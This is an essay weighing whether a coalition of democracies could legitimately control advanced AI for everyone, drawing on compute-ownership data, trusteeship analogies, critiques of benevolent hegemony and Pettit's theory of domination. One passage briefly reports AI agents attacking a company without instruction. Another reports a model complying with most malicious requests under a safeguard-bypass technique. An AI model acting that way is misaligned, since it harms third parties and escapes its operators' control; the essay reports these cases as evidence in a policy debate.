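# Whether a coalition of democracies can hold advanced AI on behalf of all humanity

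## The proposal and the terms of the dispute

Several AI developers, officials and scholars propose that a coalition of democracies should lead the world in advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Members would share AI and its supply chain with one another and restrict adversaries' access. Advocates say this would protect everyone, including people outside the member states, but critics doubt it. The central question is whether a person in Chengdu, Lagos or Tehran would have reason to accept a few allied democracies controlling the most capable AI.

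Dario Amodei, a leading advocate of the proposal, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial stake in how governments treat AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to become any nation's dominant source of military and economic power, and wants democracies to hold it jointly and draw other countries in. At a lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for an American-led coalition, according to The Indian Express article *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*.

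Governments have since taken some steps in this direction. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, but two of them, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, have hereditary rulers and are not democracies. When reporters asked whether the agreement could affect a coming summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should benefit all humanity and objected to closed and exclusive groupings. Both sides claim to speak for humanity, so that claim alone cannot resolve the dispute.

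### Why control may end up in few hands

Developers need very large amounts of computing power from specialised chips to train and run advanced AI. In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The other 18% or so went to all other countries combined.

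Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. "Control by democracies" would therefore mean, at least at first, control by a few firms under American law, and the coalition's other members would depend on both those firms and that law.

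The figures for China are the least reliable. Epoch AI's ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. Adding it to the ownership count would give China roughly 8%, and adding the top of the range would give it 12 or 13%. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) also treat their figures for China as lower bounds, because their coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count, gave the United States about 75% of total AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. None of these adjustments or estimates brings China close to the United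 States.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and chips from the American designer Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. A government that can tell a handful of firms whom to supply can therefore slow down everybody else. China's main domestic substitute is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Catching up also gets harder over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the combined computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a country that bought the same amount of new compute each year would see its share of world purchases halve every nine months.

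But compute is an imperfect measure of who has the best AI. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The US lead is much smaller by this count than in the chip figures, though the count includes historically significant and highly cited models as well as the most capable ones. Epoch AI also notes that the top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. A state with a tenth of the total could in principle put much of it into one project and stay near the frontier for a while. But Epoch AI adds that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make it harder for such a project to keep up.

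Another argument rests on AI building better AI. Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a number of authors reason about the next step. Once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, they argue, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress, and the developer with the best systems improves them fastest. Anyone who reached that stage with even a small lead could widen it until nobody else could catch up.

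This is a conjecture, and much of it depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that two developers follow the same path, with one always six months behind. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year, the leader's systems are always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same delay makes them 64 times as capable. A short lead becomes overwhelming only if progress accelerates a great deal, and only if the follower does not steal or copy the leader's methods in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about military power in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that other states could keep rough parity if AI strengthened armies gradually, so a decisive advantage would require both an extremely rapid leap and a way around nuclear deterrence. The evidence that a few countries and firms hold most of the hardware is therefore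 much stronger than the evidence that one of them will gain a permanent lead.

The dispute also rests on the assumption that someone will control advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues classify the plan for a democratic coalition under what they call the dominance doctrine, the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power. Other writers in their survey expect humanity to lose control of such systems, in which case it matters much less who built them. Still others expect AI to replace much human work without allowing any one actor to dominate the rest.

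### Stewards, trustees and the right to rule

A steward is anyone who controls advanced AI and claims to do so for the benefit of others, whether or not the claim is true. Trusteeship is stricter because a trustee holds power solely for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries, under duties that the beneficiaries, or someone acting for them, can enforce. If a trustee held advanced AI for humanity, everyone would be a beneficiary, whatever government they lived under.

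A family trust shows how the parts fit together. A woman leaves her savings to her three grandchildren and names their uncle to manage the money until they are grown. He may invest it as he judges best, but he may not lend it to his own business. If he does, a guardian can take him to court on the children's behalf. He also has a duty of impartiality, which means he must give due regard to each child's interests and favour none without a reason that serves the trust. He may spend more on the girl who needs an operation, because the money is there to look after the children and her need is greatest, but he may not spend less on the boy because of his own quarrel with the boy's father. A person in Chengdu would be in much the same position as that boy, since the coalition's quarrel is with the Chinese government.

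Legitimacy is the right to rule or to set rules, as distinct from ruling well. If a will puts an uncle in charge of children's money, the will gives him the right to manage it. A neighbour who guessed the bank password would have no right to manage the money, even if he doubled it for the children.

The comparison is imperfect, because the grandmother owned the money and chose the uncle, whereas nobody gave advanced AI to the democracies for safekeeping. Companies built it, largely with investors' money. An advocate of the coalition could say that its members owe outsiders only what any owner owes a stranger, chiefly not to injure them. Amodei himself does not call the coalition a trustee, and he writes that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. But a coalition that defends its control by saying it serves all humanity is claiming more than ownership, and it is fair to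 ask what duties it accepts. If advanced AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, its holders will also affect people everywhere, including people who never dealt with them.

### Comparison, benefit and right

People who argue about the coalition often treat three different claims as one. The *comparison claim* is that the coalition would be better for outsiders than the likely alternatives, such as an autocracy leading in advanced AI. The *benefit claim* is that the coalition would leave outsiders well off. The *right claim* is that the coalition would be entitled to decide for them.

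Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a town and the farms downstream depend on the same reservoir. The town seizes the dam just before a gang that would have sold the water at ruinous prices, but then releases too little for the farms to get by. The comparison claim is true of the town, because the farmers are better off than they would have been under the gang, but they are still poor and the town didn't ask them before acting.

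In another version of the story, there is no gang, and the likely alternative is a joint board of townspeople and farmers that would have run the dam very well. The town seizes the dam anyway and sends down plenty of water, though somewhat less than the board would have sent. The farmers are well off and the benefit claim is true, but they would have done better under the board, and the town had no right to take the dam.

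Finally, suppose that the farmers freely elect the town's engineers, rather than the board, to run the dam under a charter. The engineers keep to the charter but misjudge a dry year and lose the whole crop, which the board would have saved. The engineers had the right to decide, but they left the farmers badly off, and worse off than the board would have left them.

The three claims therefore need different evidence. Judging the comparison claim requires a forecast of what would happen without the coalition, and the answer depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. A coalition might look attractive compared with Chinese dominance but unattractive compared with a working agreement that included China. Judging the benefit claim requires knowing what outsiders would receive and how much counts as being well off. The right claim depends on who authorised the coalition and who can hold it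 to account. Good results do not establish it, as the case of the neighbour with the password shows.

Amodei mainly argues that it is better for the strongest states to be democracies than autocracies, because powerful AI could make autocratic repression deeper and perhaps permanent. He writes more tentatively that coordination among members could help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. He does not claim that the coalition has a right to govern outsiders, but he would have members deny chips to adversaries and make clear the disadvantages of staying out. These decisions would greatly affect people who have no part in making them, which raises the question of whether the coalition has a right to make them. In her reply, as VOA reported it, Mao appealed to the benefit of humanity but gave no reason to think that outsiders would fare better if China led.

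### Three groups of outsiders

The answers may also differ among outsiders. A *rival population* is the people living under a government that the coalition treats as an adversary, not the government itself. People in Chengdu and Tehran belong to rival populations. When the coalition withholds chips from their rulers, it also withholds them from their hospitals and universities. But some of these people may fear their own government's use of AI more than they fear the coalition, so people in Chengdu may not share Beijing's objections. The two cities also differ, because residents of Chengdu can use the products of China's own strong AI developers, while Iran has no comparable industry.

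People in other autocracies, such as Kazakhstan, live under unelected or barely accountable rulers with whom the coalition has no quarrel. Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where the country became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). Its government has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion. Kazakhs will gain from such deals only as far as their government passes the gains on, and it could also use the technology to watch them. For people like them, a coalition on good terms with their ruler might be more dangerous than one that kept its distance.

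The remaining group lives in democracies too weak to matter in the coalition. Nigeria holds multi-party elections, so a person in Lagos has a government that can claim to speak for her, but the country builds no frontier models and has little to bargain with. Experts told The Korea Times that countries without powerful models of their own may have limited influence and face pressure to choose a side. The Indian Express reported that many officials in much richer democracies, in Europe and Britain, were reminded how much they rely on American suppliers when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in 2026 and the company disabled access to them. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr think such countries could gain some leverage over AI companies by acting together, even without frontier models. In an essay summarised by PYMNTS in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*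 (2026), they suggest that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements.

A person can move from one group to another without doing anything. In August 2026 the US government was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's framework, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (AsiaOne, 2026). Under such a rule, a Kazakh engineer could lose access to the coalition's technology because her government signed China's framework in Shanghai without consulting her.

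### Four positions

Katzke and Futerman describe the United States as choosing between a project led by America and its allies and a control regime that includes China. Two more positions emerge when we ask what outsiders could accept.

Supporters of the *entente strategy*, a term from 2024, hold that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead in advanced AI and then offer outsiders benefits in return for cooperation. They favor this because they think the other likely leaders would treat outsiders worse.

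Critics call this *benevolent hegemony*, meaning dominance by one state or bloc that its defenders justify as good for all. They object that outsiders would be at the mercy of a power they could not check, even if it treated them well.

Advocates of *shared control* argue that rival states, especially China, must take part in governing advanced AI because a race for the lead would endanger everyone, including the winner.

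Supporters of *impartial trusteeship* would let a coalition hold advanced AI only if it gives due regard to everyone's interests, including those of rival populations, and only if outsiders, or someone acting for them, can enforce its duties.

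## The case that a democratic coalition protects everyone

Supporters of the entente strategy claim more than that democracies should defend themselves. They hold that people everywhere, even those living under governments that the coalition opposes, would be better off if democracies led in advanced AI. No advocate sets out the whole argument in one place, but its strongest version, put together from what they wrote between 2024 and 2026, runs as follows:

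1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it overwhelming military and economic power.
2. Someone will lead, and if the democracies do not, the Chinese government probably will.
3. AI can replace the people who carry out repression, so an autocracy with advanced AI could make its rule permanent.
4. Elections, courts and legislatures restrain the rulers of democracies, and autocracies have nothing comparable.
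5. A coalition of democracies can share AI's benefits with outsiders and admit any country that meets its standards.
6. Therefore everyone will be safer and better off if a coalition of democracies leads.

### How the plan developed

In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. One passage, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and opposes, proposes an entente. This coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. That would give it a clear lead, though perhaps only for a time. The coalition would use the lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting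 democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off taking the same bargain and giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

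In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that he feared the alternative because today's autocrats are limited by what people will do for them, and autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had the clearest path to this kind of rule, because China combines an autocratic government, a surveillance state and AI second only to America's. But he ranked democracies with strong AI as the second greatest danger, ahead of other autocracies and of AI companies like his own. He compared these democracies to an immune system, which we need but can turn on us.

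Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American AI models were several months or more ahead of China's in May 2026, and it compares two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has done little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than its rivals do. Anthropic expects the longer lead to let democracies set the rules for AI and negotiate with China from a position of strength. It also expects companies to take more care over safety when no rival is close behind.

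In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but by September 2026 he was asking developers to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal for outside evaluators.

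Amodei still wants democracies to keep their lead, however. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he would let their developers slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes him as expecting his proposed restrictions to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. In 2024 the lead was mainly a source of power over adversaries, but now it also gives democracies time to make AI safe.

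All these documents come from one company and its chief executive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that restrictions on Chinese companies would protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Global Times has a stake of its own, but the restrictions would hold back Anthropic's competitors. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's account of the facts, such as how much Chinese developers owe to copying, needs support from people who do not stand to profit.

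### The coalition's goals and entry standards

The fullest description of the coalition is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay of June 2026 in which Amodei lists six operating goals. They would affect members and outsiders very differently:

| Goal | What members would do | Likely effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries | Rival populations lose access along with their governments |
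| Reduce AI's risks | Adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and track misuse together | Protection from accidents and attacks that would cross borders |
| Share the benefits | Spread economic gains within the coalition and harmonise drug approval | Possible help for developing countries |
| Defend one another | Build enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power, and share intelligence | No guarantee of protection, and a stronger opponent for adversaries |
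| Reject AI-powered repression | Forswear it and adopt safeguards at home | Protection only if their own government joins |
| Cooperate on the economy | Coordinate income support and stabilisation if AI destroys jobs | Indirect gains from a steadier world economy |

Reducing AI's risks is the only goal that would clearly protect a person in Lagos or Chengdu as much as one in Ohio. If a terrorist used AI to make a contagious disease, the disease would also spread to countries outside the coalition.

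The fifth goal includes entry standards, which would require members to adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. He wants courts, legislators or senior officials to be able to restrain autonomous weapons, and he wants to ban their use at home. He would stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies for bulk analysis. He also thinks anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. The United States would not yet meet these standards, since Amodei presents the safeguards as reforms it still has to make. He does not explain who would judge whether a member met the standards, or what would happen to a founding member that fell short.

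The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, Amodei thinks the members would still be in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments. The standards concern how a government uses AI more than how it came to power, so an unelected government might qualify. For example, if Kazakhstan's rulers had to give up AI surveillance of their critics to get the coalition's chips, and if somebody checked that they had, people there would gain a protection that their own country's politics does not give them.

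### A version from outside the industry

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes that the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies form a partnership to build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, so private and national projects might later merge into it. Belfield wrote the paper with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

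Belfield compares this partnership with leaving frontier AI to large companies and with a project run by one country. He ranks the partnership first on five of seven criteria: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a harmful race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

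Belfield's main reason is that secrets are hard to keep in a project with many partners. Allies and companies would want to know what they were paying for, and several countries would debate the project in public. One leader could not easily turn it against citizens or use it for a surprise attack on another state, because too many people would have to agree. Adversaries would therefore have less to fear from it than from a purely American project. The partnership could also show them edited safety results, and might one day accept inspections. Belfield suggests that an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee the project and the transfer of its models to users. Amodei does not propose a comparable outside overseer for the whole coalition in his essays.

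The partnership would be less joint than its name suggests, though. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and only notify or consult its allies. Allies could object or leave, but the clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its security services, so an ally that left could not take the machines with it.

The comparison also leaves out some alternatives. Belfield considers only Western projects, since he thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the danger of espionage. The omission matters only if he is wrong about that, in which case he has ranked the partnership above two weaker options and left out a stronger one.

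### What people in rival states might gain

Advocates do not regard the Chinese people as the enemy. Amodei writes that they are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression and have no say in what their government does. Anthropic says it does not seek to undermine their interests. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have achieved.

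The argument depends on the fact that enforcers can stop a ruler by refusing orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler with an army of obedient drones would not face such refusals. Someone in Chengdu who expected herself and her children to live under such a ruler might well want her government to fall behind in AI, even if her local hospital got worse software as a result.

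The evidence from Xinjiang shows that AI can extend repression, but the claim that AI can make it permanent is a forecast. Autocrats also fall because their allies turn on them, because they die without an agreed successor or because the money runs out. AI surveillance might help a ruler catch plotters early, but the ruler would still need to trust whoever ran the system. Amodei himself sometimes writes that such regimes would be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow, and sometimes that their repression could be permanent. Still, permanent repression would do so much harm that even a modest probability of it deserves weight.

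It is less clear that a coalition's lead would prevent the Chinese government from using AI to automate repression. A lead of 12 to 24 months means China gets the same systems 12 to 24 months later. If some level of AI is enough to automate repression, the Chinese government will still reach it unless something else changes. Chip controls could help by leaving it with too little computing power to watch everybody. But in an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of AI of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a surveillance system that cost 16 times too much would become affordable in two years.

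Amodei sees part of this problem. He writes that even if no power could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. He therefore wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain autocracies and limit what they do at home, but he doesn't explain how it would limit what they do at home. The bargain of 2024 suggests one way, since Beijing might accept limits on repression in return for AI's benefits. Yet a government that relies on repression to survive has the strongest reason to refuse, and its people would then get neither the limits nor the benefits. There is also a dispute over whether such an offer would amount to coercion.

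So a person in Chengdu could gain if the delay gave her country time to change, or if her rulers took the deal. A person in Taipei or Lagos has a simpler reason to favour the coalition, since its lead might protect her from Chinese power whatever happened inside China. But the coalition has not asked people in China whether they agree with it, and their lack of a say in their own government's choices does not show that they do.

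### How much a lead would decide

To explain why a lead in AI could bring overwhelming power, Amodei says a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. But Anthropic's target is a lead of one to two years, and nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain with a lead that short.

Amodei also warns that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Bauschard replies that a better model is not enough to produce a drone. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and it could lead in AI models while another country leads in robots. Chinese models are by some measures already as capable as American ones, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues,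 and that democracies need enough capability to deter attack. This more modest position requires democracies to avoid falling far behind, but does not require a commanding lead.

The case for a coalition assumes that a lead in advanced AI would bring overwhelming power. That power would also let the coalition do whatever it liked to outsiders, whose safety would depend on its restraint. If a lead would bring only moderate power, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous than the coalition's supporters fear, and the coalition would be less able to contain anyone.

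Perhaps nobody has to lead. Two blocs might stay roughly level, or rival states might agree on joint controls, as advocates of shared control propose in order to avoid a dangerous race. Amodei answers that a balance between the blocs would do nothing for people inside the autocratic one. He has become more open to cooperation between rivals. In January he called himself a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, but in September he made global coordination the third step of his plan. Once coordination with Beijing is a real possibility, an argument that compares only an American lead with a Chinese one is incomplete.

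Even that narrower comparison is less one-sided than advocates suggest. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reason to prefer American developers, but publishing results and refusing malicious requests are only part of safety. The incident that alarmed Amodei most in 2026 happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledges similar though less severe ones at Anthropic.

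### Whom the checks protect

Elections, courts and a free press restrain democratic governments, and this is the best reason to trust them with a dangerous technology. But the argument about enforcers applies to democracies too, since the chance that soldiers and officials might refuse to help is part of what stops an elected leader from seizing power. Amodei accepts that AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around existing safeguards, and adds that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. So the contrast between democracies and autocracies depends on reforms that democracies have yet to make.

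Those reforms mostly protect citizens. In the June essay, Amodei finds no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans, but thinks that defence against foreign adversaries can justify them. He also wants to keep Americans' data from government agencies, but neither rule would do much for a resident of Tehran.

Others would give her some protection. Courts and legislators could restrain an army's autonomous weapons abroad if their powers applied wherever the army used them. In January Amodei also suggested treating some uses of AI, including certain kinds of mass surveillance and attacks with autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity, a category that protects people of any nationality. Outside evaluators in AI companies would also protect her if they prevented an accident that spread around the world.

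Democracies also have a less direct check. Their voters and journalists can object to what their governments do to foreigners, and in a coalition one member's public can object to what another member does. Belfield's point about surprise attacks relies on this. The check gives democracies a real advantage over governments that can silence their critics, but it works only when enough voters care, and the foreigners who are harmed have no vote. An attack on Amodei's essay in Current Affairs, an American magazine, cited recent American conduct abroad as a reason not to count on this check. Democracies do have checks, then, but these are much better evidence that a coalition would protect its own citizens than that it would protect everyone.

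### What the coalition would owe outsiders

The argument assumes that a coalition can share the benefits of AI, but its conclusion that everyone would be better off requires that the coalition actually do so. The advocates' own statements do not establish that it would. In 2024 Amodei spoke of offering benefits in exchange for support. In June 2026 he wrote of spreading them within the coalition and added that coordination could help bring them to developing countries. He does not mention an amount or a duty to share.

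Belfield discusses countries outside the partnership in a footnote. He notes the fairness argument that people who share the risks of AI should also share its benefits. But he observes that many international agreements look more like deals, in which poorer countries receive benefits because they have something to offer, such as genetic resources. For AI, they might offer data or help in preventing misuse that could also harm rich countries. He leaves their bargaining power for further research. His account suggests that a country with nothing to trade might have to rely on generosity.

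Openness to new members would narrow the gap, because members share in the gains. But outsiders would have little say over the terms of entry, which the founders would already have written.

The argument supports a version of the comparison claim. If the only alternative is that the Chinese government gains a commanding lead, many outsiders have good reason to prefer the democracies, and many people in China may too. The benefit claim depends on a commitment to share the benefits, which nobody has yet made.

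The claim that a coalition has the right to hold AI for everyone needs a different kind of premise. Anthropic comes closest to supplying one when it writes that responsibility for shaping AI's rules should rest with democratically elected governments. Belfield ranks his partnership first for legitimacy partly because several accountable governments would take part, although he uses "legitimacy" to mean that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits. In both cases the governments' authority comes from their own voters. An American election can authorise a president to act for Americans. Adding other democracies, such as Japan, increases the number of people who have given their authority, but the coalition still has none from a voter in Lagos, who elected a different government, or from a person in Chengdu, who has never had the chance to elect one.

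## The charge that this is benevolent hegemony

Some people in American security and technology circles privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", according to *The Hopium Wars*. Critics call it benevolent hegemony, a phrase two American writers used in the 1990s for a policy they advocated. Their argument has much in common with the case for an AI coalition, and critics saw how that policy worked in practice in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

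### The doctrine of the 1990s

Five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (Kristol and Kagan, 1996) urged the United States to pursue "benevolent global hegemony". It defined a hegemon as a leader with preponderant influence and authority over everyone else in its domain. The presidents of Russia and China had just denounced "hegemonism", and the article advised Americans to take this as a compliment.

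They wanted the United States to add $60 billion to $80 billion to a yearly defence budget of about $260 billion, so that countries like China and Iran would see no point in competing. They also wanted it to work towards regime change in some hostile states, including China. They didn't think this would often set American interests against the good of others, because they believed America's moral goals and its basic national interests were almost always in harmony. As evidence that others accepted American dominance, they noted that Europe and Japan supported it and mainly worried that the United States would withdraw.

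Two years later, Kagan argued in *The Benevolent Empire* (1998) that American hegemony was good for much of the world's population and better than any realistic alternative. He thought Americans acted out of self-interest, having learned from the Second World War that their own safety and prosperity depended on other people's. They therefore rebuilt the economies of future competitors and risked nuclear attack to protect allies. Kagan also thought that democratic habits had taught Americans to compromise. He cited the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who observed that the United States gave way to its allies so often in the early Cold War that some historians think the Europeans were managing the Americans.

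But Kagan opposed giving other states an equal say. He argued that countries too weak to solve a crisis have little reason to demand a solution and may obstruct the one country that could provide it. He thought France and Russia had done this over Iraq, where they could block the United States but could not deal with Saddam Hussein themselves. Kagan concluded that in the hardest cases the strongest power should decide to act and then ask its partners whether they will join.

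Amodei's plan is less one-sided, since several democracies would agree on common standards. But like Kristol and Kagan, he wants a lead so large that adversaries give up competing, and he expects others to join because members do better. His "eternal 1991" refers to the same moment of American predominance that they wanted to prolong.

### Fukuyama's objections

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had long been close to the neoconservatives, a group that included Kristol and Kagan, but he broke with them over the Iraq war. He explained why in his book *America at the Crossroads* and in *After Neoconservatism* (2006), an essay adapted from it. Kristol and Kagan had predicted that other nations would have less to fear from American power because American foreign policy was unusually moral. Fukuyama observed in the essay that the invasion instead united much of the world against the United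 States. VPM's *Excerpt* (2006), an extract from the book, adds that the extent of American power made even the country's closest allies anxious.

Fukuyama's first objection is that, under the doctrine, the United States claimed a right to attack states that might threaten it later, but would have been the first to object if Russia, China, India or France had claimed the same right. It also judged other governments while refusing to let the International Criminal Court judge its own conduct. He also doubted that American voters would support costly projects abroad for long. His last objection is that a benevolent hegemon must also be competent, and the United States had misjudged both Iraq's weapons and the difficulty of building a democracy there. He thought the underlying problem was that the world lacks good institutions for making states answer to one another, even though we know fairly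 well how to make a government answer to its own people.

Some of these objections apply directly to AI. Advocates of the coalition would let the leaders in a vital technology withhold it until other countries change how they govern. Democracies would object if China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, withheld them until its customers adopted its system of censorship. Advocates can rightly reply that demanding an end to repression is morally different from demanding censorship. But the coalition would also have to decide harder cases, such as whether a government's use of AI against terrorism amounts to repression. It would also need to judge how close its rivals were to dangerous AI, often from the kind of secret intelligence that was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

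Fukuyama's other objections apply less well to the AI coalition. He was criticising a country willing to act without its allies, and he still thought it would be a tragedy if the United States withdrew from the world. He also distrusted the United Nations and preferred a variety of overlapping institutions. One of his models was Kosovo in 1999, when the United States worked through NATO because Russia was blocking action at the UN. Supporters of the coalition could therefore claim that it follows his advice, although working through NATO made the United States answer to its allies and not to the people of Serbia, whom NATO was bombing.

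### Mill's community of equals

The idea that some peoples fall outside the normal rules between nations is much older. In 1859, a year after leaving the East India Company, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* that countries should generally stay out of one another's internal struggles. But he applied this rule only to "members of an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe". In a part of the essay later reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he wrote that peoples he called barbarians had no rights as nations except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become nations as soon as possible.

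Mill's two reasons were that such peoples could not be relied on to follow the rules in return, and that they might benefit from foreign rule. He asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off if they had never belonged to the Roman Empire. But he accepted that a civilised government could wrong such peoples, because the ordinary rules of morality between individuals still applied.

Amodei does not say that any people is unfit to govern itself, and his entry standards concern what governments do with AI. His reasons for restricting autocracies are also more concrete than Mill's, since we can observe a government using AI to track dissidents. But the coalition's members, like those of Mill's community of nations, would decide who met the standard, and those who failed would lose the treatment that members gave one another until they improved. Mill was confident that he could tell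 which peoples were ready, but few people now trust his judgment, and the people he called barbarians had no way to correct it.

### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, named after a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, explains what might be wrong with even a kind hegemon. Suppose that an enslaved man has a kind master who lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks the man is unfree even though nobody interferes with him, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody could stop him. The man has to stay on good terms with his master, watch his moods and hope the master does not sell the estate to someone crueller. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is used kindly or not at all.

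Interference without domination is also possible, because domination depends on who controls the power to interfere. A woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If she asks for it tonight and he refuses, he is interfering with her, but he is following her instructions and she can change them.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) applies the theory to relations between peoples. He argues that states should not dominate their own people, and that no other state, international agency or multinational company should dominate a people either. A woman in Tehran might therefore want help against a government that dominates her, but that would not give the helpers a right to dominate her in its place. Pettit's inclusion of companies also matters because a few American firms own most of the world's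 AI compute.

Kristol and Kagan unintentionally support part of this account. In *The Present Danger*, they argued that resentment of American dominance comes mainly from American power itself rather than from arrogance, so more restraint would not remove it. They accepted this resentment as a drawback of pre-eminence. On Pettit's theory, the people who resent this power may have a fair complaint even if the United States never abuses it.

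Critics of the AI coalition could use the theory to argue as follows:

1. A state or bloc dominates people if it can interfere in their lives at will, however well it treats them.
2. A commanding lead in advanced AI would give the coalition the power to interfere in outsiders' lives.
3. Outsiders would have no control over how the coalition used that power.
4. Therefore the coalition would dominate outsiders, even if it treated them well.
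5. Treating people well does not give anyone a right to dominate them.
6. Therefore the coalition could not justify its position by promising to treat outsiders well.

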